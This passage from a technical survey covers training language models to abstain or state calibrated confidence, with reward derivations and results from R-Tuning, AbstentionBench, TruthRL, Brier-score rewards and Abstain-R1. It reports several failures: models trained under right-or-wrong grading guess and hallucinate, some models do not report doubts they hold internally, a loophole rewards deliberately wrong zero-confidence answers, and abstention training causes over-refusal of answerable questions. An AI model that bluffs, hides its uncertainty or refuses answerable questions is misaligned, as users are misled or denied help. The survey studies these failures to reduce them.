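A model that refuses to answer withholds its best guess, even if that guess would have been right 70% of the time. Developers can instead train a model to answer and say how confident it is, as the main version of R-Tuning does with "I am sure" and "I am unsure".

Training on these two labels can teach finer degrees of confidence. Suppose that the model cannot tell the questions in a group apart, and that a share c of them have the label "sure". If the model gives "sure" a probability of s, its average loss on the label is

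− c log s − (1 − c) log(1 − s)

This is lowest when s equals c. If 70% of the labels are "sure", the model learns to give that word a probability of 70%. A developer can read this probability and set the minimum for showing an answer. A user who sees only the most probable text would read "I am sure" every time. To show users the probability, a developer could train the model to write "70%" after questions for which seven of ten sampled answers were right.

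Zhang and colleagues combined the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer, then measured how well this combined score ranked right answers above wrong ones. On familiar kinds of ParaRel question, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 94.4%, barely above the 94.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On new kinds, it scored 77.3%, compared with 64.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on the new kinds than it did with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 74.6% compared with 78.1%.

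They also tried labels that do not depend on knowing which answers are right. They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the entropy

u = − sum over the different answers of p log p

where p is the share of the ten samples that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers give 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest entropy received the label "unsure". In all 12 comparisons, the resulting models ranked their answers better than ordinarily fine-tuned models did when their confidence came from sampling ten answers during the test. This saves computation, but consistency is not the same as truth. A model that always says "Sydney" has an entropy of 0, so its training data would contain the label "sure" for Australia's capital.

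Another weakness of R-Tuning is that it puts "I am unsure" only after correct answers. If the original model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, the training text becomes "Canberra", followed by "I am unsure". The model therefore learns which questions are hard rather than whether its own answer is right. This version also trains the model on facts it doesn't know, although these experiments made only one pass through the data, which probably limits the harm.

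Learning to refuse does not by itself make a model's confidence more accurate. When the prompt contained only irrelevant documents, the copy that refused most appropriately in Zhou and colleagues' study was less well calibrated than a copy trained to always answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) compared 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented things, recent events, obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. Models that declined to answer more often were not reliably better at stating their confidence when they did answer, though 14 models are too few to be conclusive.

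### Unfamiliar kinds of question

Refusal training carries over to new subjects, but less precisely. The 13-billion-parameter model declined 70% of new kinds of ParaRel question, compared with 56% of familiar kinds. Before this training, the model had correctly answered about a fifth of the new questions it later declined, compared with an eighth of the familiar ones.

Users also ask questions that a model can't answer however many facts it knows, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets for *AbstentionBench*, covering missing details, false assumptions, outdated information, matters of opinion and questions whose answer nobody knows. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem,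 even without an outright refusal.

No model that Kirichenko and colleagues tested did well throughout. Within the Llama family, increasing the size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average. To see the effect of fine-tuning, they examined Tülu 3, a family of models with a public copy from each stage of training. Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO mostly increased abstention, but ordinary fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model's reply to an unfamiliar question resembles the replies it learned for other unfamiliar questions.

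Fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% in two models, including on mathematics problems with missing information. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports a similar gap: reasoning models (2025) identify internally that a problem has no solution but do not report this in their answers. A system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention with little loss of precision, so developers should compare any new training method with this cheaper option.

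The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have not clearly solved the problem. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 2026 and found no significant association between correct abstention and either model size or release date. When models were given no documents, turning on reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, by 14 percentage points on average. With reasoning on, models often denied that the thing they were asked about existed instead of admitting that they didn't know.

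### Later training can remove the habit

A model that has learned to abstain can lose that ability when a developer fine-tunes it on something else. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took two chat models that could say when they didn't know something and fine-tuned them on facts about invented subjects or recent news. They then asked questions the models had no way of answering, and human judges decided whether each reply admitted not knowing. The table gives the range of results across both models and three sets of new facts.

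| Training on the new facts | Replies that admitted ignorance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | 0% |
| LoRA | 0–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–19% |
| Mixing in other examples | 49–81% |
| SEAT | 95–100% |

For example, one model originally said it had no information about a death that Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The death was Pope Francis's, which occurred after the model's training data ended. After ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, the model answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

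SEAT trains only a random subset of the model's parameters. It also makes a copy of each training example with an invented name in place of the real subject, and penalises the model for changing its predictions on the copy. The penalty is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in self-distillation, but it applies to subjects the model should still know nothing about. The models learned the new facts almost perfectly, so they were not just refusing everything.

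These results suggest that training a model on corrections after abstention training could undo the abstention training, because corrections often contain facts that are new to the model. A developer could also apply Shen and colleagues' penalty to the corrections, for example by changing "What is the capital of Australia?" to ask about an invented country, in which case the model should still reply that it doesn't know.

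## Rewards for abstaining and for accurate confidence

Before training, R-Tuning labels the questions a model should decline, and these labels go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring answers the model writes during training. A low score marks an error without a label in the text. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", training teaches the model to guess.

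Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and an automatic checker gives each one a reward. The advantage of an answer is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

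### When a guess pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

This is more than 0, the reward for abstaining, when

p > k / (1 + k)

The threshold is 0% for k = 0, 50% for k = 1, and 75% for k = 3. The table shows the average score for answering.

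| Chance of being right | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A model with a 60% chance of being right about Australia's capital should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0 or 1, but abstain if it is 3. Without a penalty, even a random guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining.

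Giving credit for abstaining works in the same way as penalising errors. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, states the general threshold, a rule that dates from 1970. If R stands for the reward for each outcome, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds

(R_abstain − R_wrong) / (R_right − R_wrong)

Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer therefore give the same 75% threshold as a penalty of 3.

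### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) use the case k = 0 to explain why hallucination persists through the training that follows pretraining. They show that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed use this grading. The tenth gives partial marks, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers use test scores to choose data, methods and models, so these tests favour models that guess.

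*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

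One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When the questions included the rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

Penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks best. Ravikumar applied penalties to published SimpleQA results for eight older models. GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy, with 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3 Haiku ranked last, with 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong, but it overtook GPT-4o at a penalty of 1. At that penalty, a system that always abstained would have beaten all eight, so Ravikumar recommends reporting scores at several penalties, along with how often each model abstains.

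### How ordinary reinforcement learning removes abstention

Training for mathematical reasoning commonly gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models this way on about 40,000 competition problems. In some cases, the models' refusal rate on unanswerable questions fell by more than 80%.

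To restore refusals, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model, o3-mini, had made unanswerable. For example, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". Answering "I don't know" to these problems earned 1 point. The table shows how often the trained models refused questions that have no answer.

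| Model | Mathematics: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The loss of accuracy in mathematics was usually small. On four tests of answerable problems, accuracy changed by between −5 and +2 percentage points. It fell by 3 to 10 points on a fifth test, which had only 40 problems. But the factual test contained no answerable questions, so it could not detect over-refusal. In a sample of the altered problems, about 13% failed the researchers' own check, so training may have rewarded some mistaken refusals.

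This reward teaches a model to recognise faulty questions rather than to admit ignorance. If u is the chance that a problem is unanswerable and p is the chance that the model solves an answerable one, refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p. When a question clearly has an answer, such as one about a person's date of birth, u is 0, so refusing earns nothing and the model still gains by guessing.

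### A penalty for wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained other models with a two-way reward that gave −1 for both abstaining and wrong answers.

Suppose a group of four replies to one question contains three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under the two-way reward, all four receive −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.75. "I don't know" has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes abstention more likely. If the group contains two right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average is 0.25 and abstaining has an advantage of −0.30. In general, training favours abstention when a group contains more wrong answers than right ones.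 This is the same 50% threshold as before, and applying it doesn't require labelling questions as known or unknown.

The researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average results in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | No documents: right | Wrong | Abstained | With documents: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
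| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The two-way reward gave the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. Without documents, the model trained with the three-way reward gave about 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the untrained model, and about one fewer right answer. R-Tuning led to almost as much abstention as the three-way reward, but 11 fewer right answers and 13 more wrong ones, so the model trained with the three-way reward was better at choosing when to abstain.

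The difference was larger on school mathematics, which was not part of the training. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

Wei and colleagues also tried labelling questions in advance. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and gave 1 point for abstaining if none was right. Adding this to the three-way reward lowered the score on CRAG (right answers minus wrong ones) from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the fixed labels became outdated as the model learned.

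### How much abstention is too much

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. Wei and colleagues varied this reward on CRAG, with documents in the prompt, and the table shows their results.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

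They conclude that a reward of 0.5 leads to excessive abstention, because the number of right answers minus wrong ones falls from 37.2 to 34.7. But that measure counts an error as doing as much harm as a right answer does good. If an error does three times as much harm, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 3.1 and the model trained with a reward of 0 scores −1.6. A medical service and a quiz game could therefore reasonably choose different rewards.

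Vague answers complicate this kind of scoring. Kalai and colleagues contrast a specific bluff, "September 30", with the cautious "Sometime in autumn". A model with no information about a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date, but a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the season. If the checker accepts a season as a right answer, a penalty for errors could teach the model to be vague even when it could give the correct date. If the checker counts the season as wrong, the model gets no reward for partial knowledge. Tests with short, definite answers largely avoid this problem. Ravikumar considers the problem unsolved for long answers and conversations.

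### Why honest confidence earns the highest reward

A model can also give its best answer together with a confidence q, such as 70%. The Brier score is the squared gap between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the average penalty is lowest when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% confidence, 0.25 if it states 50% or 90%, and 0.30 if it states 100%. Squaring the gap is essential because, without it, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so overstating confidence would reduce the penalty.

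The Brier penalty has a loophole when used alone: a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

c − (q − c)²

When the model states its confidence honestly, this reward averages p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly.

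Some penalties that favour honest confidence can still make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

Under the Brier reward, the model never gains by withholding an answer. The developer or user can apply the threshold instead, for example by ignoring answers with a stated confidence below 75% when a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer given with a stated confidence of 10% is not a hallucination in the sense used here, because the model does not present it as fact.

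### What the Brier reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering facts, science, common sense and mathematics.

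To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration gap | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
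| Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, while the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on the other tests. Asking the model to discuss its uncertainty helped much less than the Brier reward did. On HotpotQA, the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward still had a calibration gap of 0.34 when prompted to discuss its uncertainty, but the model trained on the Brier reward had a gap of only 0.09 when told to skip the discussion.

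The gap of 0.03 makes the model look better at judging its own answers than it is. A model that stated 62% after every answer would have a gap near 0 on HotpotQA, since about 62% of its answers would be right. Its average Brier penalty would be 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.24, only a little higher than the trained model's 0.21. The trained model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the improvement on HotpotQA may therefore come from learning the usual success rate on that test.

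This kind of confidence does not transfer well to tests with a different success rate, which helps explain the gap of 0.21 elsewhere. Some skill did transfer, since on the other tests the model ranked a right answer above a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 50% after training with the right-or-wrong reward. Its statements could also contradict each other. When it answered the same question several times, its confidence in the different answers sometimes added up to more than 100%.

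In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with written discussions of uncertainty. This improved calibration on other subjects, reducing the gap from 0.25 to 0.18, but lowered accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

### Agreement between answers

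A developer can also reward a model for stating confidence that matches how consistently it answers. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu have the model answer each question ten times, adding "sure" or "unsure" each time. A second model groups answers with the same meaning. "Sure" earns a point if the answer belongs to a group of at least five, and "unsure" earns a point if the group is smaller. An answer marked "unsure" counts as an abstention.

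Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that outputs the wrong answer "Sydney" six times out of ten would earn a point for high confidence in it, so An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers.

They trained on ParaRel, the set of short factual questions used for R-Tuning, and measured reliability with the combined score that penalises both hallucination and over-refusal. With Llama 3 8B, their method scored lower than R-Tuning on ParaRel (74.3 compared with 79.0) but much higher on trivia questions from outside the training data (70.8 compared with 49.5). The original model answered 68.4% of the trivia questions correctly, compared with 61.7% after training with their method and 26.3% after R-Tuning.

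Much of the advantage over R-Tuning may come from reinforcement learning in general, not from scoring each answer separately. Reinforcement learning with a single uncertainty label for each question gave a reliability of 65.0 on trivia.

### Rewards for saying what is missing

A refusal is more useful if it explains what prevents an answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) give the example of a problem that defines x but asks for x² + y, where a good reply would point out that y is undefined. Their reward depends on whether the question has an answer, and following the required format earns a further point in every case.

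| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" without the right explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small language model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table shows results on a test of about 2,900 questions from several fields.

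| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

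The full training improved every measure except over-refusal, which rose slightly. But the model trained without unanswerable questions scored about 10 points higher on the answerable ones, so learning to refuse made the model worse at answering them. Removing the penalty for mistaken refusals made the model refuse more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

The reward for a good explanation also affects when a model gains by refusing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem if the problem is answerable. If the model can explain the flaw, it gains by refusing when it is more than 60% sure that the problem is flawed. Without the right explanation, it would need to be more than 83% sure. However, refusing an answerable question always scores worse than guessing. Like the reward that Shi and colleagues used, this one does not train a model to admit that it has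 forgotten a fact.

Prompting can achieve similar results in a larger model without any of this training. With five examples in its prompt, a 32-billion-parameter model refused 66.2% of unanswerable questions, gave the right explanation for 60.1%, and correctly answered 70.8% of answerable questions.

### Hallucination in recent commercial models

OpenAI wrote in its summary of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when reasoning, but still does so. However, most models of that time did poorly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis whose index subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives 0 for abstaining. According to Ravikumar, only three of the 36 models in the 2025 results scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

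GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, set an accuracy record of 57% on AA-Omniscience. The website Live in the Future reports that when the model lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. That would make nearly 39% of all its answers wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would score about 18 points per 100 questions, a good result compared with most of the 2025 models. With a penalty of 3, it would score about −60, far below a system that always abstained. The model's greater knowledge left fewer questions on which it could hallucinate, but it still rarely abstained on those.

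These figures do not show whether rewards for abstention or accurate confidence have improved commercial models. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data and many parts of its training, and any of these could change how often it hallucinates. The clearest evidence for the rewards comes from Wei and colleagues and from Damani and colleagues, who trained small open models and compared different rewards on the same starting model.
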